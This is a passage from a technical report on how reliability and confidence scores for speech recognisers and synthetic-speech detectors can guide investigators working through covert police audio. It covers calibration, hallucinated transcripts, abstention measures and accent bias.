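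The predictor by Javadi and colleagues is closer to Borrelli's. To make its training examples, they took a sentence and a noise and searched for the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which the audio language model's word error rate was no higher than zero, 10 and 30 percent in turn. They used these three limits to decide how much noise to add for an example of each of their four classes.

They also take the features from the audio language model, which converts sound into long lists of numbers and then uses these to produce text. The predictor learns which moments of the recording to weight more heavily and averages the lists accordingly. Borrelli's method gives every window the same weight, although the maximum and minimum preserve some extremes. Since the model has to convert the sound anyway, the prediction requires almost no extra computation, and it is ready before the model produces any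 text.

### Predictors that also use the transcript

If a police force runs a recogniser on every recording, the predictor can use the transcript as well as the sound. Kocharov and colleagues developed such a method for audio from recorders that young children wear all day so that researchers can study the speech around them. Nobody controls where the speakers stand or what else is making noise, so these recordings resemble covert audio more closely than noisy audiobooks do. The test data contained 193 minutes of adult speech in 8,570 utterances, from families in Britain, Canada and the United States.

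The method transcribes each utterance with a small and a large version of Whisper and measures how far the two transcripts differ. Both versions should produce the same words when the sound is clear, but their transcripts tend to differ when it is poor. Several classifiers combine this difference with other features, including Whisper's confidence, to predict whether the large version's word error rate is below 30 percent. Only 37 percent of the speech met that threshold. The researchers tested the classifiers on each of four collections of recordings after training them on the other three.

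| Lowest score accepted | Speech kept | Kept utterances with a low error rate | Low-error utterances found | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | | | 51% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 77% | 70% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 81% | 61% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 98% | 16% | 6% |

With a cut-off of 0.9, nearly everything that remains is worth reading, but the method discards 84 percent of the utterances that Whisper transcribed acceptably. The figures in the table also depend on a person having marked where each utterance begins and ends. When software marked these points instead, the mean error rate of the selected speech was between 18 and 33 percent, depending on the collection.

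The mean error rate gives every utterance the same weight, so a one-word utterance of "yup" that Whisper writes as "yep" has a 100 percent error rate and counts as much as a long sentence. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, instead divides all the errors in a set by all the words, so long utterances count for more. Investigators can't directly compare error rates calculated in these two ways.

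Kocharov and colleagues examined 200 utterances that the method had accepted even though Whisper's transcript differed from the human one. A third of the differences were trivial, such as "going to" for "gonna". In another 42 percent, Whisper had added, dropped or changed words, often making the speech more complete or grammatical. The remaining quarter were real mistakes. In one, Whisper transcribed "should hide it up on the couch" as "She eyed it up on the couch". Such an error matters little to researchers who count words, but an investigator would miss a remark about hiding something, in a transcript that the method had marked as reliable.

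Automatic transcripts are less reliable for nouns than for verbs. Kocharov and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the automatic and human transcripts. Across all utterances, the correlation was 0.64 for nouns and 0.88 for verbs, and selecting the better utterances raised it to 0.81 and 0.94. Most nouns are rarer than common verbs, and they suspect that recognisers replace rare words with common ones when the sound is poor. The names of people, places and drugs are nouns, and many are rare.

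Estimates of noise and echo made no difference once the other features were included, so the researchers dropped them from the public version. *Predicting the Reliability of Automatic Speech Recognition in Long-form Recordings*, a bachelor's thesis by Galama (2026), also found that Whisper's confidence and the difference between the two transcripts were especially useful. Even so, a predictor may not need the transcript. Javadi and colleagues' predictor put 83 percent of recordings in the right class, compared with 75 percent for Fe-WER, which uses both the sound and the transcript. A single estimate of noise probably leaves out too much, while a recogniser's internal description of the sound retains far more. Nobody seems to have compared the Finnish method with that of Javadi and colleagues on the same real recordings.

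Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, also use a second recogniser, but choose the best one available. Their method combines a count of the differences between the two transcripts with a measure of how closely the meaning of the text matches the sound. They tested it with more than 40 recognisers on 14 sets of recordings, including medical consultations and simulated air traffic control that they had kept out of the training data. The estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rates in every setting. This is useful for comparing recognisers, but an error of 10 points is large when a good and a mediocre transcript may differ by only 20. Two recognisers can also make the same mistake, such as dropping a mumbled "not", and their agreement would then be mistaken for accuracy.

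A score for a whole excerpt doesn't show which word is wrong. Li and colleagues address this with a program that normally generates speech from text. They give it a transcript and calculate how probable the recorded sound would be if the transcript were right:

discrepancy at one moment = −log (probability of the recorded sound, given the transcript and the sound so far)

The discrepancy rises where the words don't fit the sound. When Li and colleagues used it to choose among five candidate transcripts of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 15.0 to 11.9 percent. The method is better at comparing transcripts of the same recording than at judging a single one, because even the best candidate may be bad. It also doesn't produce a score between 0 and 1. An investigator could still use it to find the places where two recognisers disagree and listen to those first.

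### Scores for speaker identification

US patent 12,567,401, *Evaluating reliability of audio data for use in speech processing*, dates from March 2026 and mainly concerns identifying a speaker. In its main example, the system divides a recording into two-second excerpts, so the hour recorded in the car would become 1,800 excerpts, each with its own score. A single score for the whole hour could lead an investigator to discard a clear minute between two passing lorries, or to use the noisy parts along with it.

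Some of the features, such as the signal-to-noise ratio and the amount of echo, would also suit a transcription score. Others describe the voice itself, including small variations in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. The system also looks for variety in the sounds, because two seconds of a drawn-out "aaah" may be clear but reveal less about a voice than two or more different syllables. To train the system, developers run a speaker identification program on excerpts whose speakers they know and record which ones it identifies correctly.

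The system then selects the best excerpts, either all those above a cut-off or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and uses them to calculate the probability that the unknown voice belongs to a particular person. Using a fixed number is risky because the system will select that many excerpts even if all of them are useless. The patent is not evidence that the method is accurate, since an inventor can patent a method without showing how often it is right.

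### Scores for human transcribers

Forensic researchers in Rome wanted to know whether a person, not a machine, could transcribe an intercepted conversation. Costantini, Paoloni and Todisco, in *Intelligibility assessment in forensic applications*, adapted an older measure called the speech transmission index so that it no longer needs a clean copy of the speech. The loudness of speech rises and falls as one sound follows another, and noise and echo flatten these changes. The program splits the recording into seven frequency bands, measures how strongly the loudness in each band varies, and expresses the result as an apparent signal-to-noise ratio between −15 and 15 dB. It then converts this to a number from 0 to 1:

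index = (apparent signal-to-noise ratio + 15) ÷ 30

The score for the recording is a weighted average of these numbers. To test it, the researchers had 24 listeners write down Italian sentences mixed with babble and simulated echo. The correlation between the score and the share that listeners got right was 0.95 for whole sentences and 0.96 for words. Both correlations compare averages for just six combinations of noise and echo. Individual sentences and listeners vary much more than averages do, so the score is probably less accurate for a single intercept.

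Roy, Vosoughi and Roy (2010) managed a team of transcribers. Their system, described in *Automatic estimation of transcription accuracy and difficulty*, estimates how accurate a finished human transcript is and how difficult a stretch of speech will be to transcribe. The accuracy estimates correlated well with how far different transcribers agreed, and the difficulty estimates correlated strongly with the effort transcribers put in. A manager could use the difficulty estimates to give the hardest parts to the most experienced people. Roy and colleagues also mention skipping difficult speech entirely, which may be acceptable in a large research collection. It may not be acceptable for the recording from the car, where the difficult part might be two suspects whispering about where they had hidden a weapon.

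## Confidence scores from speech recognisers and synthetic speech detectors

Borrelli and colleagues' method predicts reliability from the sound alone, before anyone runs the recogniser. Recognisers and synthetic speech detectors can also produce confidence scores for their own output with almost no extra computation, but a recogniser can give a high score even to a whole sentence that nobody spoke.

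### From word probabilities to a confidence score

Most current recognisers build a transcript out of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the program gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all tokens

A word's confidence score combines the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a recogniser builds the surname "Sutton" from "Sut", with a probability of 0.95, and "ton", with a probability of 0.60. The mean is 0.78, the minimum is 0.60 and the product is 0.57. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) uses the mean. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum and the product both worked better with Whisper, perhaps because one doubtful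 piece is enough to make a name wrong. Two programs could therefore give "Sutton" quite different confidence scores from the same probabilities.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested their scores on seven Russian lectures of 20 to 40 minutes. They marked about 5 percent of the words as uncertain and caught 35 percent of the wrong ones, seven times as many as random marking would have caught. However, the lecture halls were fairly quiet, and the figure leaves out words that the recogniser missed, which have no tokens and so no score. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "I did not do it", the four remaining words can all have a confidence of 0.99.

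Confidence scores can also be too low. Many recognisers build several candidate transcripts at once and keep the one with the best total score, so the final text may contain a token that was the second choice at its own step. Jia and Van hamme point out that a second choice can't have a probability above 0.5, and a third choice can't have one above a third, even if it is right. They train a tiny program, with fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers, to correct the score using the token's rank and the scores of the rest of the transcript.

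### Text that nobody spoke

The probability of each token depends on both the sound and the tokens before it. If a door slams in an empty room and a recogniser starts its transcript with "Thank", then "you" gets a high confidence score whatever the microphone picked up next, because it follows well from "Thank". *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that solve mathematical questions, where the tokens of an answer can be highly probable given an earlier mistake.

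Engineers call invented text "hallucination", and it is common when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test by Barański and colleagues in which a large version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues report that the same version produced text for 86.88 percent of their non-speech recordings. The rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose. Three newer recognisers tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) also produced text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise.

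Recognisers also invent text when somebody is speaking. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 excerpts from each of several collections. They used a language model to compare each automatic transcript with the correct one and decide whether the recogniser had invented text. The table gives some of their results for a large version of Whisper.

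| Recordings | Word error rate | Excerpts with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech in the home | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The medical and court recordings had almost the same word error rate, but invented text was more than three times as common in the court recordings. In one legal excerpt, a speaker said "para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", and a smaller version of Whisper produced "How much is the tail?" The exact percentages are uncertain because people don't fully agree on what counts as invented. On a sample of very poor transcripts, agreement was 0.71 between two human judges and 0.60 between a human and the language model.

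Some invented text has low confidence, and developers often discard output with a low average probability. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) did this in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* before they analysed a medium-sized version of Whisper on sentences with added noise. The noise had the rhythm and frequencies of speech but no words. In the noisiest recordings, 10 to 20 percent of the remaining tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7.

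Another remedy is to delete phrases that a recogniser is known to invent, such as "Thank you for watching", but this is risky for shorter phrases because a suspect may really have said "thank you". Aparin and colleagues instead adjust Whisper's internal representation of the sound, which lowered the rate of invented text from 86.88 to 27.33 percent but made transcripts of real speech slightly worse. The method in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, designed for whispered speech, had a rate of only 4.5 percent on noise. A police force would still need to check that a program like this doesn't also discard faint speech.

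*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence written over silence is worse than an error message, because later programs cannot distinguish it from a real transcript. The paper also notes that developers train other recognisers on Whisper's output. Those recognisers may learn to produce the same false phrases, so agreement between two related recognisers is weaker evidence that a transcript is correct.

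### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy of the outputs that receive it. If a recogniser marks 200 words 0.9 and 150 of them are right, accuracy is 75 percent, so the score overstates accuracy by 15 percentage points. The scores may still rank words correctly by how likely they are to be right. If only half of the words marked 0.6 are right, an investigator who checks those first will find errors faster than one who starts with the words marked 0.9.

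To measure calibration over a whole transcript, researchers sort the words into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (words in the group ÷ all words) × |mean confidence − share correct|

Suppose the transcript has another 800 words, with a mean confidence of 0.98 and 97 percent of them right. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.038. This looks small because the easy words outnumber the others. Jia and Van hamme therefore also report the largest gap in any group, which is 0.15 in this example. On audiobooks, the uncorrected word scores of their recogniser had an average gap of 1.67 points and a largest gap of 17.91 points. The correction reduced these to 0.35 and 8.17.

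Ranking, or how well the scores place correctly recognised words above incorrect ones, is separate from calibration. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This chance is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect order. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged, even if calibration improves.

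A common adjustment of this type, called temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, dividing by 2 takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. This is the correction the 200 words need. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55, which is still lower than 0.75.

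Huo and colleagues used a more selective version, which lowers the confidence only of tokens that a small program has identified as probably overconfident. In heavy noise, confidence matched actual accuracy much more closely, with the expected calibration error falling from 0.086 to 0.036. But the scores were hardly any better for telling right tokens from wrong ones, as the equal error rate fell only from 28.8 to 27.8 percent. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of wrong tokens that pass equals the share of right tokens that fail.

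A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an investigator decide where to listen. This happens if a recogniser marks every word in a transcript 0.75 and 75 percent of the words are right.

An investigator who has two hours to spend on the most doubtful passages of a recording needs scores that rank the passages well. Calibration hardly matters, because the investigator will stop when the time runs out. Calibration matters once somebody sets a cut-off and nobody checks the material beyond it. For example, a police force that accepts words marked 0.9 because it can tolerate one error in ten would get one in four with the 200 words. A cut-off also needs good ranking, because calibration alone can't separate the right words from the wrong ones.

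Investigators also need both good ranking and good calibration when they put words from several recordings in one list. Words marked 0.80 in a quiet interview might be right 80 percent of the time, while words marked 0.85 in a noisy car are right 60 percent of the time. If the list starts with the lowest scores, the investigator will check the interview words first, although the car words are more often wrong. This can happen even if the order within each recording is perfect. Scores are comparable between recordings only if they are about equally well calibrated on each.

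### Whether a synthetic speech detector is right

A synthetic speech detector typically calculates a probability p that a voice is machine-generated. This differs from the probability that the detector is right about a particular recording, which Salvi, Bestagini and Tubaro (2023), in *Reliability Estimation for Synthetic Speech Detection*, trained a second network to predict. They ran an already trained detector, the neural network RawNet2, on recordings whose origin they knew. The second network received the detector's internal representation of each recording and learned to predict whether the detector's decision was correct. It scored each recording in segments, and in the original evaluation they counted a recording as unreliable only if every segment scored below 0.5.

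Pascu, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards generalisable and calibrated audio deepfake detection with self-supervised representations*, dispensed with the second network and calculated the entropy of the detector's own probability:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy measures the uncertainty in p, the detector's probability that a voice is fake. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. It is also 0.47 when p is 0.1, because the detector then gives a 0.9 probability that the voice is real. With only two possible answers, entropy ranks recordings by how close p is to 0.5, so it adds no information to p. Entropy takes little compute, but it is misleadingly low when a detector wrongly gives 0.99.

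Pascu and colleagues also built a new detector. They took a large speech model that others had trained on 436,000 hours of recordings in many languages, left it unchanged, and fitted a simple classifier with fewer than 2,000 adjustable numbers to its output. They trained the classifier only on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, and tested it on In-the-Wild, which contains recordings from YouTube.

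| Test recordings | Equal error rate, RawNet2 | Equal error rate, new detector | Expected calibration error, new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.9% | about 0.5% | 1.8% |
| In-the-Wild | 46.7% | 7.2% | 16.1% |

A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real voices. Guessing gives 50 percent, so RawNet2 was almost useless on In-the-Wild. The new detector separated real from fake quite well there, but its probabilities were off by an average of 16 percentage points.

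Pascu and colleagues compared the two reliability methods by discarding the recordings that each flagged as unreliable, then measuring how many remained and how accurate the detector was on those. Entropy did better at every cut-off on both collections. Both methods did worse on In-the-Wild, especially the second network. A stricter cut-off still raised accuracy there with entropy, but not with the second network. Pascu and colleagues also included real voices in the test. Salvi and colleagues had originally used only fake ones, on which a detector that calls everything fake with high confidence would get a perfect result.

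The comparison doesn't establish that entropy is better than a second network in general, because the second network depended on the internal representation of RawNet2, which performed poorly on unfamiliar recordings. A fairer test would add a second network to the newer detector.

The paper also shows that a well-calibrated detector can rank recordings badly. One of the smaller speech models had an expected calibration error of only 2.8 percent on a collection called TIM, but an equal error rate of 90 percent, so it ranked real voices as more suspicious than fake ones. This is possible because the collection has about 20,000 fake recordings and only 430 real ones. A detector that gave every recording a probability of about 0.98 of being fake would be well calibrated on this collection, even though it couldn't distinguish fake recordings from real ones.

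The mix of real and fake recordings in a detector's training data also affects how an investigator should read its probabilities. The training data from ASVspoof 2019 contained about 45,000 fake and 5,000 real recordings, a ratio of 9 to 1. A detector perfectly calibrated to that mix would give a 90 percent probability of being fake to a recording with no evidence either way in its sound. If one in 100 recordings in a real investigation is fake, the correct probability for that recording is 1 percent. Developers can correct for the mix, but they need to know the share of fakes in police work, which they can only guess.

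Other detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) tested one called AASIST, which had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent on the 2019 recordings and 17.39 percent on a 2021 collection. The paper attributes the increase to telephone lines and compression, which were absent from the training recordings but are present in prison calls and wiretaps.

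Equal error rates understate the problem in practice. Researchers calculate them by using the right answers for the test recordings to choose the best cut-off, whereas an investigator has to use a cut-off chosen earlier on other recordings. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) audits how badly such cut-offs can perform on new recordings.

### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

Instead of attaching a low score to a doubtful result, a program can withhold the result. Researchers call this abstention and describe it with two figures:

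coverage = cases with a result ÷ all cases

selective error = wrong results ÷ cases with a result

Suppose a detector is wrong about 100 of 1,000 recordings. It abstains on the 200 with the highest entropy, which include 70 of the mistakes. Coverage is then 80 percent, and the selective error is 30 ÷ 800, or about 3.8 percent, down from 10 percent. Abstaining on 200 recordings at random would have left the error at about 10 percent. Coverage and selective error mean little without each other, because a detector can get its error close to zero by deciding only the easiest few cases. Somebody also has to examine the 200 recordings without a result.

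Abstention is harder to evaluate in a transcript because the recogniser may leave single words blank. Suppose somebody says "meet me at the old mill" and the recogniser produces "meet me at the gold mine". Two of the six words are wrong, so the word error rate is 33 percent. If the recogniser leaves those two words blank instead, the error rate depends on how the evaluator treats the blanks. Counting them as missing words still gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33 percent, even though the transcript no longer gives a false meeting place. Excluding them gives 0 ÷ 4, a perfect score, but the transcript still lacks the meeting place.

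Bondarenko and colleagues considered it unclear how to calculate the word error rate in this situation and used other measures. *Selective WER* (2026), an anonymous paper, adds that removing words can change how the two texts line up, which may create errors that weren't there or hide real ones. It recommends reporting the rate under both ways of counting, together with the coverage. However, its formula for the remaining words counts wrong and added words but not missing ones, so a recogniser whose only error was dropping the "not" from a denial would score a perfect 0. Its measures have been tested only on artificial transcripts.

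Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a single measure that treats a blank as less harmful than an error:

reliability-aware score = (right words − errors − α × words left blank) ÷ words spoken

The formula is slightly simplified. To set α, Huang and colleagues asked 42 people whether a transcript with errors or one with blanks in their place was more reliable. An α of about 0.51 best fit the 980 answers, so a blank lowers the score roughly half as much as a wrong word. In the example, the transcript with the gold mine scores (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33, and the one with blanks scores (4 − 1.01) ÷ 6, or 0.50.

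This setting is probably too lenient for police work. If a word has a probability q of being right, writing it adds q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, to the score on average, while leaving a blank adds −0.51, so writing scores better whenever q is above about 0.25. A recogniser tuned to this measure would write down even words with a nearly three-in-four chance of being wrong. Even if a blank scored zero, the threshold would only rise to 0.5. A measure for investigators would have to penalise wrong words more heavily.

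Huang and colleagues also trained the smallest version of Whisper to leave blanks. They first replaced its mistakes in training transcripts with a blank symbol, then rewarded it for higher scores. On clean audiobooks, the score rose only from 0.860 to 0.881. With noise as strong as the speech, the gain was about 0.27. Some of this probably came from the extra training on noisy recordings, since they compared it with the original Whisper, which didn't have that training. On clean audiobooks, simply blanking low-confidence words achieved less than a quarter of the gain from training.

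### Scores on unfamiliar audio

Confidence scores are most useful on difficult recordings, but these are often unlike anything in the training data. This is a serious objection to relying on the scores, because a score can fail for the same reason as the program it assesses. A detector that was never trained on recordings from a prison telephone line has no basis for a good decision about one, and neither does a second network trained to predict the detector's errors from its results on other recordings. A very accurate detector also makes few mistakes on familiar recordings, so the second network has few examples of errors to learn from.

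Part of the problem is mathematical. A simple classifier like the one used by Pascu and colleagues adds up the evidence into a number z and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, p is 0.5, and when z is 5, p is 0.993. An unusual microphone can change the features in ways unrelated to synthetic speech and still push z far from 0. The detector then assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to a recording about which it should be uncertain. Farooq, Uddin and colleagues report in *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) that detectors of manipulated faces are often overconfident about unfamiliar manipulations. Zheng and Seidman report in *Post-hoc Selective Classification for Reliable Synthetic Image Detection* (2026) that synthetic image detectors often fail when conditions change, and propose that the detectors abstain.

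Speech recognisers can lose calibration gradually. Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate rose quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech, but its confidence remained fairly well calibrated until the noise was 5 to 10 dB stronger. Up to that point, the scores fell along with the accuracy. In heavier noise, they became much too high. An investigator might therefore get useful warnings of errors in speech recorded on a busy street, but not in whispering recorded next to a running engine.

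One response is to recalibrate the score on recordings similar to those in the case. The correction by Huo and colleagues worked well on new sentences and speakers, but the type of noise was the same as in training. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* offers some evidence that a correction can also work on other types of recording. Jia and Van hamme trained theirs on audiobooks and report that it remained well calibrated on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Their recogniser got 45.8 percent of words wrong on Common Voice, compared with 4.6 percent on audiobooks. The correction's inputs, such as a token's rank among the alternatives, may depend less on the type of recording than the sound itself does.

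For synthetic speech, *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) used a stricter test. For each of eight families of voice generators, it fitted the recalibration without any fakes from that family, then tested it on that family. The equal error rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower than with a simple combination of scores. Most of the miscalibration was among the highest scores, which users are most likely to act on.

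Recalibrating a recogniser takes a modest amount of work. If a police force checks 200 words marked 0.9 and finds 150 right, the measured accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to show that accuracy falls short of the 90% the score implies. The true margin is wider because errors tend to cluster, so the words should come from many recordings. With covert audio, it is hard to find words that anyone can be sure about. The police could record people reading a known text in the same type of car with the same device, but this wouldn't reproduce the way suspects talk when they believe they are alone.

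A synthetic speech detector is harder to recalibrate than a speech recogniser. A police force can record real voices over the same telephone line as the disputed recording and count how many the detector wrongly flags. It can also generate fakes with the software available, but not with programs it doesn't know about.

The other response is to detect that a recording is unfamiliar and treat its score as unknown. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* measures how sensitive a detector is to the speaker's identity and uses this to predict the detector's mistakes. The method ranked a mistake above a correct decision about 95 percent of the time on familiar recordings. It did so more than 84 percent of the time on the 2021 recordings, although the detector's error rate was 21 times higher there. Farooq and colleagues use disagreement between several types of evidence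 as the warning sign and report better calibration on unfamiliar faces, but this may not work equally well for voices.

Atwany and colleagues measured how unfamiliar whole collections of recordings were to a recogniser by calculating the distance between its internal representations of each collection and of audiobooks. This distance correlated at 0.91 with the increase in invented text. Calculating it doesn't require a correct transcript, so a police force could do the same for its own recordings before relying on any scores. However, the correlation comes from a small number of collections, and a collection that is close to the training data on average can still contain a few very unfamiliar recordings.

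A warning of this kind also appears only if the program can measure what makes the recording unfamiliar. A new voice generator that produces clean, ordinary-sounding speech might trigger no warning, and the detector could then give a fake voice a high probability of being real.

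## Whether to listen first to the audio scored high or low

Investigators who can't listen to everything can start with the excerpts that have high reliability scores, because they can search and read those transcripts quickly. Or they can start with the low-scored excerpts, because the recogniser has probably failed there and a person may still understand the speech.

### The two policies

Borrelli and colleagues intended analysts to listen first to the audio that scored high. The main advantage of this order is speed. An hour of steady talk contains about 9,000 words, which take roughly 40 minutes to read, while a keyword search of the same text takes seconds.

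Roy and colleagues come closer to a low-first policy, since they suggest giving difficult speech to more experienced transcribers. *A Validation Framework for Automated Transcription in Social Science*, a conference paper from August 2026, sets out a stricter version. It accepts transcripts with a word error rate below 10 percent for most purposes, recommends selective checks between 10 and 25 percent, and has people retranscribe everything above 25 percent. A small version of Whisper transcribed a Connecticut pardon hearing in 87 segments, 30 of which had error rates above 25 percent. Whisper invented text in four segments, and at one point repeated one English sentence dozens of times while a Spanish-speaking applicant addressed the board. The paper excludes invented text. That may be enough for a social scientist, but an investigator would still need to know what the applicant said.

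A police force would have to assign these tiers from predicted word error rates, so some excerpts would end up in the wrong one.

The better policy depends on whether the transcript replaces listening or precedes it. If it replaces listening, every error stays in the text. Investigators can then safely rely only on high-scored transcripts, and even those can omit a crucial "not". They should spend their listening time on the low-scored audio, where the transcript is too unreliable to replace the recording.

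When investigators have a transcript before they listen, they use it to find passages to play. Someone who searches for the surname "Sutton" and plays each result will notice if the speaker said "certain". Starting with the high-scored transcripts makes sense here because a search works best on accurate text. However, the search never finds passages where the speaker said "Sutton" and the recogniser wrote "certain", and these are probably more common in the low-scored audio.

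An investigator may also intend to play the recordings but run out of time. The transcript then replaces listening, even though no one decided that it should.

### The value of a minute of listening

A simple rule can help investigators choose between excerpts of equal length:

value of listening = chance that the excerpt matters × chance that the machine's version is wrong in a way that matters × chance that listening corrects it

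The second probability applies only to excerpts that matter, and the third only to those that also contain an important error. The table applies the rule to five one-minute excerpts, using invented figures.

| Excerpt | Matters | Important error | Listening corrects it | Corrections per 1,000 such excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear talk in a kitchen | 2% | 5% | 95% | 1 |
| Talk in a moving car | 2% | 60% | 50% | 6 |
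| Whispering beside a running engine | 2% | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| Clear speech in a dialect that defeats the recogniser | 2% | 70% | 90% | 13 |
| Clear talk that mentions the suspect's warehouse | 40% | 5% | 95% | 19 |

Listening to the kitchen excerpt has little value because the machine's version is probably right. Listening to the whispering has just as little value because a person probably can't understand it either. Under a strict low-first policy, investigators would start with the whispering, although their time would be much better spent on the car and dialect excerpts.

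The last row shows why it can still be right to listen first to the audio scored high when a transcript is already available. The machine's transcript is as likely to be correct as in the kitchen excerpt, but the mention of the warehouse makes this excerpt 20 times as likely to matter.

A reliability score helps estimate only the middle factor, the chance of an important error, and only roughly, because it predicts errors of any kind. The chance that listening helps depends on who listens and on how intelligible the speech is to a person, which a separate program such as the Italian intelligibility index could estimate. Given Harrington's results for unfamiliar accents, the dialect excerpt would yield 13 corrections only if the police give it to someone who knows the dialect. The chance that an excerpt matters depends mostly on the case itself, such as who was in the car and whether the recording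 dates from the night before a robbery.

The rule also needs to account for time. If a listener has to play the car excerpt ten times, its value falls to 0.6 corrections per 1,000 minutes of work, which is less than the kitchen's. Investigators could therefore play a difficult excerpt once to judge whether it might matter, and transcribe it only if it might. They should also give more weight to errors with serious consequences, since a missed alibi counts the same under the rule as a misheard street name.

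Investigators can't know these chances precisely, but rough estimates are often enough to rank the excerpts. In most cases, the sensible plan is to read and search the high-scored transcripts, play the passages that matter, and save some listening time for low-scored speech that a person can probably understand.

### A worked example with 1,000 excerpts

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 one-minute excerpts, of which a recogniser can transcribe 200 acceptably, and a classifier predicts which ones. Borrelli's classifier had a balanced accuracy of 76 percent in a test on TV studio audio, so this example assumes that the classifier is right for 76 percent of the excerpts the recogniser can transcribe acceptably and 76 percent of those it can't.

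| | Transcribable | Not transcribable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked reliable | 152 | 192 | 344 |
| Set aside | 48 | 608 | 656 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the excerpts the classifier marks reliable, 44 percent are transcribable, compared with 20 percent of the whole collection. But it misses 48 other transcribable excerpts.

The 48 good transcripts are only a small part of the potential loss. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 excerpts matter to the case and are spread evenly across the table. About 13 of them would be among the excerpts set aside, and 12 of those would have no usable transcript. Another four would be marked reliable but have bad transcripts. An investigator who reads only what the classifier marks as reliable would have an acceptable transcript for about three of the 20. A perfect classifier would raise this only to four, because the recogniser can't transcribe the other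 16 acceptably.

Listening to all 656 excerpts once would take almost 11 hours. That may be feasible for one case, but a force with 100 times as much audio would need about 1,100 hours.

### Whose speech the classifier sets aside

The even spread in this example is optimistic. A classifier sets aside particular kinds of speech, and these may matter more than average. One kind is overlapping talk, which is common in arguments. People who don't want to be overheard may also whisper, turn up the radio or meet in a loud bar. If they do this mainly when they discuss a crime, the relevant excerpts will have lower scores than the rest of the collection.

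If a recogniser doesn't support the language being spoken, its output may be empty or invented, however clear the sound. An interpreter might understand every word, so the recording can have a very high value under the listening rule. A program that identifies the language could send the recording to an interpreter before anyone uses its reliability score.

Accents can greatly affect error rates even in good recordings. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. For each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. These gaps are larger than they would be for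 a typical accent, because the researchers chose the worst-served accent in each set. They also excluded collections with too many noisy recordings, so background noise is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Newer recognisers didn't reliably close the gap. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had grown again by the end of 2025. Changing recogniser can also make results much worse for some speakers. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS had a word error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper did for people whose English was influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. A police force that tests an update only on standard accents could miss such a change.

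*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial speech recognisers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, including Yakama speakers, who are Native American, and ChicanX speakers, who are of Mexican descent.

| Recogniser | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
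| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Mean word error rate | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

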